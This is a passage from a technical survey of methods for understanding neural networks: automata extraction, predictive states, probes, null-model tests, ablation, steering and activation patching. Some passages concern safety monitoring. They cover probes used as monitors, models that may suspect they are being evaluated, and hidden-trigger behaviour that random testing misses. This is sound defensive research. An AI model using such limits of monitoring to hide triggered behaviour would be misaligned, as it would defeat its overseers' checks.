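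They also compared two ways of finding counterexamples on networks trained to recognise balanced parentheses. Random strings, which need only black-box access, led to machines that handled nesting two or three levels deep. Counterexamples found through the state vectors led to machines that handled eight levels. One of these counterexamples was an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted, although it had made no mistakes on about 44,600 training strings. Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, scored perfectly on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The state-vector search found in 1.6 seconds that this network wrongly accepted "25.net", while random sampling found no counterexample of its own in 400 seconds.

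The email network also shows that extraction can fail. After nearly three minutes, L* produced a machine with 134 states that classified the training strings with close to chance accuracy. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small machine could describe what the network had learned.

Transformers, the design behind current language models, have no single state vector that they update. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) extends the method to them. According to Adriaensen and Maene's *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024), it first trains a recurrent network to imitate the transformer, so the extracted states correspond to the imitator's internal regions. Adriaensen and Maene instead used the transformer's own activation just before it computes its output scores. They trained three tiny one-layer transformers on each of seven languages.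 For six of the languages, extraction recovered the exact target machine in 17 of 18 runs. On the seventh, parity, which requires telling whether the number of ones is odd, the transformers were accurate only on strings shorter than the 32 symbols used in training. When a network fails to generalise, the method keeps adding states until its time runs out.

More recent work applies automata learning to larger systems and to training. *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning* (2026) compares L*, which generates its own data through queries, with two approaches that need an existing dataset, and uses L* to illustrate how few samples active learning needs. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Happe and colleagues, 2026) uses automata learning to discover the strategies of AI agents. A language model guides the abstraction, which reduces an agent's long and varied record to a small alphabet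 of events. The automaton cannot represent any distinction that the abstraction discards, so much of the choice of variables happens before L* begins.

### States as predictions

In L*, the results of tests identify a state. Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh gave this idea a probabilistic form in "Predictive Representations of State" (2001). A test is a sequence of future inputs and outputs, and its prediction is the probability of seeing those outputs if the investigator supplies those inputs. A predictive state representation consists of predictions for a few core tests, chosen so that they determine the prediction for every other test. In the linear version, the prediction for a test $t$ after a history $h$ is

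$$p(t \mid h) = m_t \cdot p(Q \mid h)$$

where $p(Q \mid h)$ is the list of predictions for the core tests and $m_t$ is a fixed list of weights. After a further input $u$ and output $o$, the prediction for a core test $q$ becomes

$$p(q \mid huo) = \frac{p(uoq \mid h)}{p(uo \mid h)}$$

Both quantities on the right are predictions for longer tests from the earlier history, so the core predictions determine them too. The representation can therefore be updated from observations alone.

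The counting machine makes a small example. Let $x$ be 1 if the machine would accept the string as it stands, and let $y$ be 1 if it would accept after one more "a". Each further "a" changes the pair by the rule

$$(x, y) \rightarrow (y,\; 1 - x - y)$$

and each "b" leaves it alone. Starting from (1, 0), three a's give (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) again. The pair predicts everything the machine will ever do, although neither number is a count. (The constant 1 stands in for a third core test, so the strictly linear version needs three.)

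A predictive state consists only of things an investigator could check. For a model that may suspect it is being evaluated, the state might include the probability of a refusal if the next message made a certain request, and the probability of a "yes" if the next message asked whether this was an evaluation. The method doesn't determine which tests to include. Littman and colleagues proved that a system with $n$ hidden states needs at most $n$ core tests in the linear version, but a large network may need far more than anyone could estimate. Golowich and colleagues found that the singular values of their matrix of logits decline slowly, which suggests that the number is very large.

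### Choosing the next query

Ashby argued that an experimenter who knows nothing about a box might as well choose inputs by throwing dice. Once there are rival hypotheses, some inputs are clearly better than others. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956 to rank experiments by how much they can be expected to reduce uncertainty. For a query $q$ with possible answers $y$, the expected information gain is

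$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = H(\theta) - \sum_y p(y \mid q)\, H(\theta \mid y, q)$$

where $H(\theta)$ is the present uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, and $H(\theta \mid y, q)$ is the uncertainty that would remain after the answer $y$. Two equally likely hypotheses amount to one bit of uncertainty.

Suppose a learner gives equal odds to the two machines from the example above, one that accepts only strings without a's and one that accepts strings when the number of a's is divisible by 3. Querying "aa" provides no information because both machines reject it, while querying "aaa" provides one bit because only the second accepts it. If one answer in ten is wrong at random, querying "aaa" provides only 0.53 bits, and a single "accepted" answer raises the probability of the second machine to 90%. Two such answers raise it to about 98.8% if the errors are independent.

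The same calculation explains why more benchmark questions may not help an investigator find out whether a model reacts to an exam-like format or to a suspicious motive. If the questions have both features, the two hypotheses predict the same reaction, so the answers add almost no information. The investigator would learn more from a prompt with only one of the features, such as a quiz question from someone who is obviously doing homework or a suspicious request in ordinary prose.

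A related idea helps evaluators decide which test items to label. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) uses a surrogate model that takes less compute to run to guide the selection, and gets better estimates of performance from less data than standard practice. The items are chosen to measure how well a model performs, so they may not distinguish between two accounts of its mechanism.

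Expected information gain depends on the list of hypotheses. If the true one is missing, the investigator can become very confident in the best of the wrong ones. The formula cannot add the missing hypothesis, whereas a counterexample in L* forces the learner to consider a machine with a state that was not on any earlier list.

### Networks that recover physical variables

Neural networks can also do the investigator's work of finding the variables. In *Discovering Physical Concepts with Neural Networks*, Iten, Metger and colleagues (2020) built a network called SciNet. An encoder compresses observations of a physical system into a few numbers, the latent variables. A decoder receives these numbers and a question, such as where a particle will be at a certain time, and must answer without seeing the observations. Training rewards correct answers and favours latent variables that are few and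 statistically independent. The researchers could then plot each latent variable against known physical quantities.

All their data came from simulations. For a damped pendulum, SciNet stored the frequency and the damping factor in separate latent variables and left the extra ones unused. For two colliding particles, it used total angular momentum. In a quantum experiment, the researchers trained versions with different numbers of latent variables and compared their prediction errors. The error fell until SciNet had two latent variables for a single qubit (the basic unit of quantum information) and six for a pair, the numbers that quantum theory requires for the states they used. When they removed some necessary measurements, the error stayed high no matter how many latent variables they allowed. An error that persists as latent variables are added suggests that a necessary signal is not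 being measured, whereas one that disappears suggests that the model had too few latent variables.

SciNet also received the angles of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and had to predict them at later times. The researchers allowed its latent variables to change only by a constant amount at each step. SciNet then stored combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun, because those angles advance steadily on the simulation's circular orbits. This result depended heavily on the constraint. Iten and colleagues stress that the investigator, not the physical system, determines what counts as a good representation. Their method also relies on training data in which the underlying quantities vary independently.

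In *Operationally meaningful representations of physical systems in neural networks*, Poulsen Nautrup, Metger and colleagues (2020) replaced the requirement that variables be statistically independent with a requirement that each question need as few variables as possible. A particle's mass $m$ and charge $q$ carry the same information as $m+q$ and $m-q$, but a question that depends only on the mass needs one number from the first pair and both from the second. The researchers therefore gave different questions to different decoders and penalised every number that a decoder received.

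A single experimental setting often cannot separate the two quantities. In a fixed electric field $E$, a particle accelerates at $qE/m$, so a particle with mass 2 and charge 4 moves exactly like one with mass 1 and charge 2. Repeating the measurement only improves the estimate of the ratio $q/m$. A head-on elastic collision can distinguish the two particles. If a reference particle of mass 1 and speed 3 hits each of them at rest, the heavier one leaves at speed 2 and the lighter one at speed 3, whatever their charges. The mass can be calculated from this speed, and the charge from the mass and the acceleration in the field.

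Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues used this combination. Their encoder received ten positions of each of two particles after a collision with a reference mass, and a series of positions as each moved under the electric force of a reference charge. Two decoders had to find the angle at which to strike a particle so that it flew into a hole under gravity, an angle that depends only on the particle's mass. Two others had to do the same in a level plane, where the other particle's charge deflected the shot. The three latent variables came to store the first mass, the second mass, and roughly the product of the two charges. The decoders for the gravity task received only the mass they needed.

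The product of the two charges appeared because the questions never required the individual charges. When the researchers gave each particle its own encoder, neither encoder had access to both charges, and each stored the charge of its own particle. The particles were the same in both designs, so the learned variables depended on how the researchers divided the observations and questions.

In all these cases the researchers already knew the physics, so they could recognise the answer. Iten and colleagues expect that in more complex settings the method may find entirely new representations, which people would struggle to learn anything from.

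### Too many queries, noisy answers and rare inputs

Even an efficient algorithm needs many queries when the alphabet is large. If each of gpt-oss-120b's 201,088 tokens were a letter, L* could need about 200 billion membership queries to learn a description with only 1,000 states. Investigators can shrink the alphabet by treating each class of messages as a single letter, but they must first decide which messages belong together.

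L* also assumes that every answer is correct. If each answer in the counting example had a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, 69% of runs would have at least one false entry among the eleven strings, and a single false entry can create a state that doesn't exist or merge two that do. A language model's answers also vary because the software samples tokens at random. To estimate a refusal probability near 50% with a standard error of one percentage point, an investigator needs 2,500 runs of the same prompt. Access to token probabilities removes the need for repeated runs when measuring single tokens, but not when measuring the overall character of a long answer.

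Behavior that only rare inputs trigger is the hardest to find. A machine that accepts one secret five-token password and rejects everything else needs only seven states, and L* could find them quickly from a single counterexample. Without that counterexample, the learner has about $3 \times 10^{26}$ candidate passwords to try, and each rejection eliminates only one. Until it tries the right password, the learner can't distinguish the machine from one that rejects every string.

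Random testing can replace the equivalence query, but it can only limit how often a proposed description and a model are likely to disagree. If the two agree on 10,000 randomly chosen prompts, an investigator can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than about 0.03% of prompts from the same source. A model with a hidden trigger could easily pass this test, because the trigger may never occur in that source. Weiss and colleagues used the internal state of networks to find errors that random strings missed, but those networks were small and processed short strings from alphabets of a few dozen characters.

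## Probes: choosing the variable, the layer and the comparison

L* needs too many queries to describe a large language model. An investigator with white-box access can instead look for one variable at a time in the activations, usually with a probe. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probing began as a way to find out what information can be read at each layer, and developers have since turned probes into safety monitors. The investigator has to choose a variable, a site, and something to compare the probe's score with, and a poor choice of any of these can lead to a wrong conclusion.

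### Fitting a probe

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, tested whether a model's activations show what a request will require before the model begins to answer. They defined three yes-or-no variables: whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world, such as booking a flight. For each variable they followed the same steps:

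1. Label examples. They used 1,600 training requests, balanced across the eight combinations of the three variables.
2. Run the model on every request and record the activation at the last prompt token in each layer.
3. Fit a separate linear classifier for each layer.
4. Compare the layers on 160 other requests, called validation data, and keep the best one.
5. Score the chosen probe on 920 test requests that played no part in the earlier steps.

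The classifier computes a score $w^\top x + b$ from an activation $x$ and answers "yes" if the score is positive. Fitting it means finding the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w^\top x_i + b)}\right) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a "yes" example and −1 for a "no". Each term in the sum is close to zero when the score is large and has the right sign. The last term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit accidents of the training examples.

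In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the probes did best on the validation data at layer 14 for outside information, layer 7 for processing and layer 16 for changes to the world. They got all three variables right for 94.0% of the test requests. Choo and colleagues wrote many of the requests in groups of eight, one for each combination of the variables' values, all set in the same scenario, so a request's topic was little help in predicting the variables. They also kept each group together when dividing the data, so that no test request was a close variant of a training request.

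### "Black or white" and "mine or yours"

A well-fitted probe can still fail because the investigator chose the wrong variable. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer network, on move lists from 20 million random games of Othello. In this board game, players place black or white discs, and each move flips the opposing discs it encloses. The network received only the names of squares, such as "D3", but learned to predict moves, and its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

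Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The error rate of their linear probes never fell below 20%. Nonlinear probes, which can draw curved boundaries, reached 1.7%. They concluded that the network did not represent the board in a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", from the viewpoint of the player about to move, instead of black or white. In the layer where this worked best, a linear probe was 99.6% accurate, compared with 74.8% with the black and white labels.

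A little algebra explains the difference. Let $m$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $t$ be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

$$c = m\,t$$

If the network stores $m$ and $t$ along separate directions, a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of them, and no weighted sum separates the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), from the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). About 53% of squares are empty in Li and colleagues' data, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colours of the rest would score about 76%. The linear probes for black and white did little better than that at any layer, and searching more layers would not have helped.

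*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that even the improved probes treat each square separately, although square and colour are distinct concepts. Similarly, if a probe for "the user is a tester" fails on a language model, the model may be storing two simpler variables that together would give the answer.

### Variables named by theory

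Nanda and colleagues found the right labels by insight. In some cases a theory supplies them. A hidden Markov model is a machine that moves at random between states nobody can see and emits a token at each move. An observer who knows the machine can at best assign a probability to each state, and this list of probabilities is called the belief state. After the observer sees token $x$, the belief $\eta$ becomes

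$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

Each entry of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of emitting $x$ while moving from one given state to another, and the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

One example is a machine that repeatedly emits a 0, a 1 and a random bit, in that order. At first, an observer gives each of its three states a probability of one third. After the tokens "01", the machine must be about to emit the random bit. After "10", it is equally likely to be about to emit its fixed 0 or its fixed 1. In both cases, the next token has a 50% chance of being 0. But the token after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 25% chance of being 0 in the second. A good predictor therefore has to distinguish the two cases even though they give the same probabilities for the next token.

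In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from such machines and used linear regression to predict the belief state from the activations. For a machine with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle, and the same fractal appeared in a two-dimensional slice of the network's 64-dimensional final activations. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the regression placed every point near the centre, so it does not produce a fractal regardless of the data.

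In a second machine, many of the 36 beliefs led to the same next-token probabilities. The activations of all layers joined together contained this set of beliefs, but the final layer alone did not, so an investigator who read only that layer would have missed it. Distances between points in the joined activations matched distances between beliefs well ($R^2$ = 0.95, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in one quantity that another predicts) but matched distances between next-token probabilities poorly ($R^2$ = 0.31).

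Later studies extended the result. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes the same geometry in both recurrent networks and transformers, and *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) applies the theory to agents that interact. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues tested six open-weight language models, mostly on newly designed machines that were unlikely to be in the training data. They filled the prompt with 20,000 letters from one of 40 machines and fitted linear probes to the last 5,000 positions. At the best layer, the probes predicted the belief state with an $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99.

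Those figures are less decisive than they look. Shuffled beliefs gave very low scores, but they are an easy baseline to beat. In one family of machines, the beliefs and the next-token probabilities are linear transformations of each other, so a linear probe cannot show which of the two a model represents. Probes also scored surprisingly well on sequences in which each letter depended on at most the previous letter. Two other families provide better evidence. In these, the activations predicted the beliefs more accurately than the true next-token probabilities did, by roughly the margin the theory predicts.

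The theory specifies the variable because the researchers built the machine that produced the data and therefore know its matrices. Nobody can write down the matrices for ordinary text, so the theory does not yet define a variable such as a model's suspicion that it is being tested.

### Searching many sites

As with the search over gpt-oss-120b's sites, testing many sites produces false hits even if none of them carries the variable. In that case, testing 800 sites (say, 32 layers at 25 token positions) at the 5% level gives 800 × 0.05 = 40 false hits on average. A report that mentions only the strongest would look convincing. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each site has to pass at 0.00625%.

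Choosing the highest-scoring site also inflates its score, because that site ranked first partly by chance. Choo and colleagues avoided this by choosing the site on validation data and reporting its score on test data. When data are scarce, researchers can repeat the choice inside each training portion of a cross-validation, as *Why2Speak* (2026) does. They can also fix the site beforehand. *Represented but misread* (2026), which looks for information about a text's authorship, compares all models at two thirds of their depth.

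The token position can matter even more than the layer. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) used the activations from a model's chain of thought to predict whether its final answer would be harmful. Across seven models and four kinds of training data, a probe on the last token had an average AUROC of 0.720. Averaging over the tokens instead gave 0.913, and taking the maximum over the tokens in each of the probe's internal dimensions gave 0.925. The last-token probe's output moved by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, so its result depended heavily on which token it read.

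They also recorded the probe's output at every token and trained a second classifier on the shape of this curve, such as its trend and peaks. This raised the score by 0.217 on average where the ordinary probe was weakest. Part of such a gain can come from correcting a probe that ranks examples backwards. On one dataset, the ordinary probe for Gemma-4-12B scored 0.307 and the curve classifier scored 0.802, but reversing the probe's ranking alone would have given 0.693.

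To predict whether an AI agent needed a tool, Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, combined activations from several layers and averaged them over the last 32 tokens before the agent's next action. They built their monitor on an automatic decomposition of the activations because people can inspect its parts, although a probe on the raw activations predicted better.

### Control tasks

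A flexible probe may learn the task itself from the training labels, using the activations only to recognise the words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. A probe can predict these tags only by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

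| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The nonlinear probe was a tenth of a percentage point more accurate than the linear probe on the real task and far better at memorising. Ranking the layers by selectivity instead of accuracy also reversed their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

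*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the control task does not resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is simply to memorise each word's tag. A good control has to match the shortcut available in the particular study.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a chain of thought would work when copied into another run. Earlier activations worked more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The paper therefore compared the probes with controls whose labels were shuffled only among activations at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

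### Probes on random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for the number of places tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with BERT, a language model from 2018, after replacing its weights with random numbers. The paper runs this randomized model on 300 sentences from film reviews and tests the main directions of variation in each layer for a correlation with whether the review was positive, deliberately without a correction. Several directions were statistically significant at the 5% level, and a probe on whole layers also predicted whether the review was positive better than chance.

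A correction for multiple tests removes the first result but may not remove the second, because a random network scrambles its input without erasing it. The activations still depend on which words the review contains, and some words are more common in positive reviews.

The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail. The examples in the last column apply them to the probes above.

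| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, the random seed or uncorrected tests | The luckiest of 800 sites |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly | A linear probe for "black or white" |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Beliefs and next-token probabilities that no linear probe can separate |
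| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The measured quantity is not the one the claim is about | Readable sentiment as proof that a network computes sentiment |

The random BERT combines the first and last of these. The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest problem, because more data of the same kind does not solve it.

Its proposed test compares the trained network with null models. The investigator analyses the trained network and records a score $T_{\text{obs}}$, such as the probe's accuracy. The same analysis then runs on $B$ copies of the network with fresh random weights, giving scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$. The p-value is

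$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of null scores} \geq T_{\text{obs}}}{B + 1}$$

If 2 of 100 random networks match the trained one, $\hat{p}$ is 3/101, or about 0.03. With 20 null models, the smallest possible value is 1/21, just under 0.05.

Combining this with a search requires many more null models. To pass the Bonferroni threshold at any of 800 sites, an investigator would need at least 15,999. Running the entire search on each null model and comparing the best scores requires far fewer, because the random networks then get as many chances at a high score as the trained one does.

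The researchers applied the test to three probes, using 100 null models for each. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks. The trained network's advantage grew in later layers, however, so the experiment does not show that BERT ignores sentiment. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly from the random networks.

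The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the way Pythia-160m, a small language model, represents their names. The input embeddings, which are the vectors the model assigns to tokens before any processing, gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Keeping these embeddings and randomising only the later layers lowered the $R^2$ to about 0.38 at the end of the network. The trained layers gave a clearly higher $R^2$ than that, so they contribute something, but the embeddings already contain much of the geographic information.

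The choice of null model determines what the test can establish. Randomising everything, including the embeddings, tests whether training matters, while keeping the embeddings and randomising the rest isolates what the layers contribute. The paper also suggests rotating the activations at random, but this cannot test an ordinary linear probe, because the probe can learn weights rotated to match.

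Probes are much more accurate on the trained Othello-GPT than on a random network. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe had an error rate of at least 25.4% on a random network, compared with 1.7% on the trained one. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe on a random network was only about 35% accurate, which is worse than always answering "empty". Their stronger baseline, which guesses the most common state of each square at each point in the game, was 61.8% accurate.

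### Do activations add anything to the text?

A probe may also score well because it is possible to predict the answer from the prompt's wording. To check this, researchers train a classifier on the text alone, often using word counts weighted toward rarer words. Besides Choo and colleagues, three other 2026 studies report this comparison. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* probes for unsafe prompts. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* probes for responses that tell users what they want to hear. *Confidence Without Cause*, by Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, probes for whether irrelevant details in a physics problem reduce a model's confidence in the right answer.

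| Study and variable | Measure | Best word-based score | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choo and colleagues: what a request requires | Accuracy on all three variables | 86.0% | 94.0% |
| The same, with misleading wording | Accuracy on all three variables | 38.6% | 60.5% |
| *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*: unsafe prompts | AUROC | 0.728 | 0.878 to 0.931 |
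| *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*: Gemma | AUROC | 0.91 and 0.97 | 0.01 to 0.03 higher |
| The same: Llama | AUROC | 0.84 and 0.88 | 0.03 to 0.08 higher |
| Mishra and colleagues: irrelevant details | AUROC | 0.651 | 0.760 |

The sycophancy probes have the highest scores outside the unsafe-prompt study and the smallest margins. In Gemma, word counts from the response do almost as well as the activations. But in the misleading requests of Choo and colleagues, the wording suggests the wrong answer. One request mentions a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 cables, then asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests a search of live inventory, but the answer is in the request. The probe still has a large lead on these requests, although its own accuracy drops by a third.

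Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading each probe score against a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well a chosen set of simple inputs predicts the variable, and the ceiling is how well the full input can predict it. The useful figure is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

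Garg trained a transformer to combine the results of simulated scientific studies, then tested it on noisier ones. The noisier data were less informative, but the network used them about as well as before. The probe's $R^2$ for a key statistic fell from 0.64 to 0.40, while the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe therefore recovered 78% of the range between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it. Without that comparison, the drop in $R^2$ might have suggested that the network had stopped tracking the statistic. Garg also rechecked four well-known claims that language models represent geography, the Othello board, truth, and the demographics of their users. Some held up against a floor computed from the text, but the text largely explained others.

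A fixed network computes its activations from the text, so they cannot contain information that the text lacks. If a probe outperforms a text classifier, that only shows that the variable is easier to read from the activations than from whatever the classifier used, and a better classifier may do as well as the probe. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) sets a stricter standard by comparing probes with a strong commercial text-embedding model that receives the story up to exactly the same character of text, and by correcting for multiple tests.

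Giving the text classifier the same text as the probed model matters most for reasoning models. In *Why2Speak*, probes beat a prompt classifier only modestly before the model reasoned, but substantially afterwards. The classifier never received the model's chain of thought, and one that did might have done as well as the probes. Chrabąszcz and colleagues gave the chain of thought to other language models and asked them to predict whether the answer would be harmful. The best of these judges reached an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.88, depending on the model under study, and the pooled probes generally did better. However, the researchers had trained the probes for this task and used general-purpose models as judges.

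The physics study includes the most demanding comparison. One of its problems gives an object's mass and speed, mentions the floor area of the laboratory, and asks for the kinetic energy. When Mishra and colleagues changed the floor area from 10 to 80 square metres, the probability that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave to the correct answer fell by almost two thirds. They built 155 such problems in four versions each and called a problem "sensitive" if an irrelevant change cut that probability by a factor of at least 1.65. They then tested whether a probe could predict from the model's activations on the prompt which problems were sensitive.

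The score of 0.760 comes from layer 18, the best of 28. With 135 problems, the highest score among 28 independent layers would average about 0.60 even if none carried any information. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the inflation from picking the best one is probably smaller, and luck cannot explain the whole result. A probe on the input embeddings scored only 0.567.

But a classifier that used only the model's uncertainty about its next token scored 0.727. The difference of 0.033 has a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141, and the researchers did not adjust the probe's score for the choice of layer. An investigator with only token probabilities might therefore do as well as one with full access to the activations. The probe scored 0.750 on whole areas of physics that it had not been trained on, but the researchers could not distinguish this from the result with shuffled labels.

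Testing a probe on new data can also show that it has learned a different variable from the one in its name. In the study of unsafe prompts, the researchers trained the probes and the word-based classifier on one benchmark and tested them on another by different authors. The probes' scores fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, and the word-based classifier's to 0.640. At their default threshold, the probes flagged between 29% and 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. The probes responded to apparent harmfulness, although the researchers had labelled the variable "unsafe".

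## Interventions: which readable signals the system uses

To learn whether a network uses a variable that a probe can read, researchers change something inside the network and measure the effect on the output. Ablation removes part of the computation, steering pushes an activation in a chosen direction, and activation patching copies an activation from one run into another.

### Ablation

If a behaviour survives the removal of a component, the network can produce the behaviour without it, and if the behaviour fails, it depended on the component in some way. Later layers still need an input where the component's output was, so the investigator has to choose a replacement value. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average output over other inputs, and resampling uses its output on one other input.

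The choice of replacement value can reverse the conclusion about what a signal does. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model that answered ten two-option questions about capital cities. Yavuz selected twelve neurons with large effects under zero ablation. Setting all twelve to zero cut the model's margin for the right answer over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons changed almost nothing. When Yavuz instead gave the selected neurons their values from other capital questions, the margin stayed the same. Their activations were nearly constant, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12 between questions, so zero was far outside their normal range. The answer depended on this constant signal. Nothing in the experiment suggested that the neurons carried information about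 any particular city, although the zeroing result alone might seem to show that they held the model's knowledge of capitals.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried ablation on a system that engineers understand completely, the processor of an early Atari games console. They removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time in a simulation and checked whether it could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the other 385 stopped one or two of the games.

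Each transistor in the chip helps to carry out a simple operation, such as adding two bits, that any program might use. Donkey Kong does not start without certain transistors, so someone who didn't know how processors work might wrongly conclude that those transistors are specific to that game. The researchers tried only three games, and a fourth might need the same transistors. Jonas and Kording suggest that ablation would be more informative if the processor repeated a single operation, because investigators could then link a failure to that operation. Similarly, if a language model stops mentioning tests after an investigator removes a component, that component may do something more general, such as handling lists of answer options.

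The same chip also had signals that were easy to read but misleading. The activity of five transistors closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, although none of them had a direct role in setting it.

### Steering

Steering lets an investigator push a variable in either direction, whereas ablation only removes it. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used steering in *Therefore I am. I Think* to study when reasoning models decide to call a tool, such as a search function. They first trained linear probes on activations from just before the first token of written reasoning. The best probes predicted whether the model would eventually call a tool, with an AUROC above 0.95 in three of four combinations of model and benchmark and above 0.90 in the fourth.

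Such a probe may only detect a property of the request, such as the lack of a suitable tool. To test whether the direction affects the decision, the researchers averaged the activations that preceded tool calls, averaged those that did not, and took the difference:

$$v = \mu_{\text{tool}} - \mu_{\text{no tool}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $h'$ is the steered one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards a tool call, and a negative $\alpha$ away from one. The table gives the share of 100 new examples in which the strongest steering reversed the model's decision.

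| Model | Benchmark | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction from an unrelated true-or-false task, with activations of similar size, never reversed a decision, so the effect is specific to the tool-call direction.

The written reasoning often changed to fit the new decision. When a user asked to hear a song and the only tool controlled the volume, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it could not play music. Under steering, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100 instead.

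These results show that steering along the direction can change the decision, but they are weaker evidence that the model had decided before it began to reason. Esakkiraja and colleagues added the vector throughout the prompt and the generated text, not only at the position where they had read it. The changes to the activation were also large. At $\alpha = 12$, the activation moves by twelve times the average difference between the two groups, probably well beyond anything the model produces by itself. At $\alpha = 4$, steering reversed only 6% to 16% of Qwen3-4B's decisions.

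### Activation patching

Patching avoids arbitrary strengths by using values that the network itself has produced. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the investigator gives the model a prompt and saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the investigator gives it a similar prompt that has a different answer.
3. In the patched run, the investigator repeats the corrupted run but replaces the activation at one site with the saved one.

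If the patched run's output moves back towards the clean output, the site carries information that matters to the answer. To measure the recovery, investigators can use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. They compute the divergence of the corrupted run's token probabilities from the clean run's, then do the same for the patched run:

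$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{patched}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the corrupted run has a divergence of 2.0 and the patch reduces it to 0.5, the recovery is 1 − 0.5/2.0 = 0.75. A score of 1 means the patch restored the clean output completely, 0 means it did not help, and a negative score means it made the output less like the clean one.

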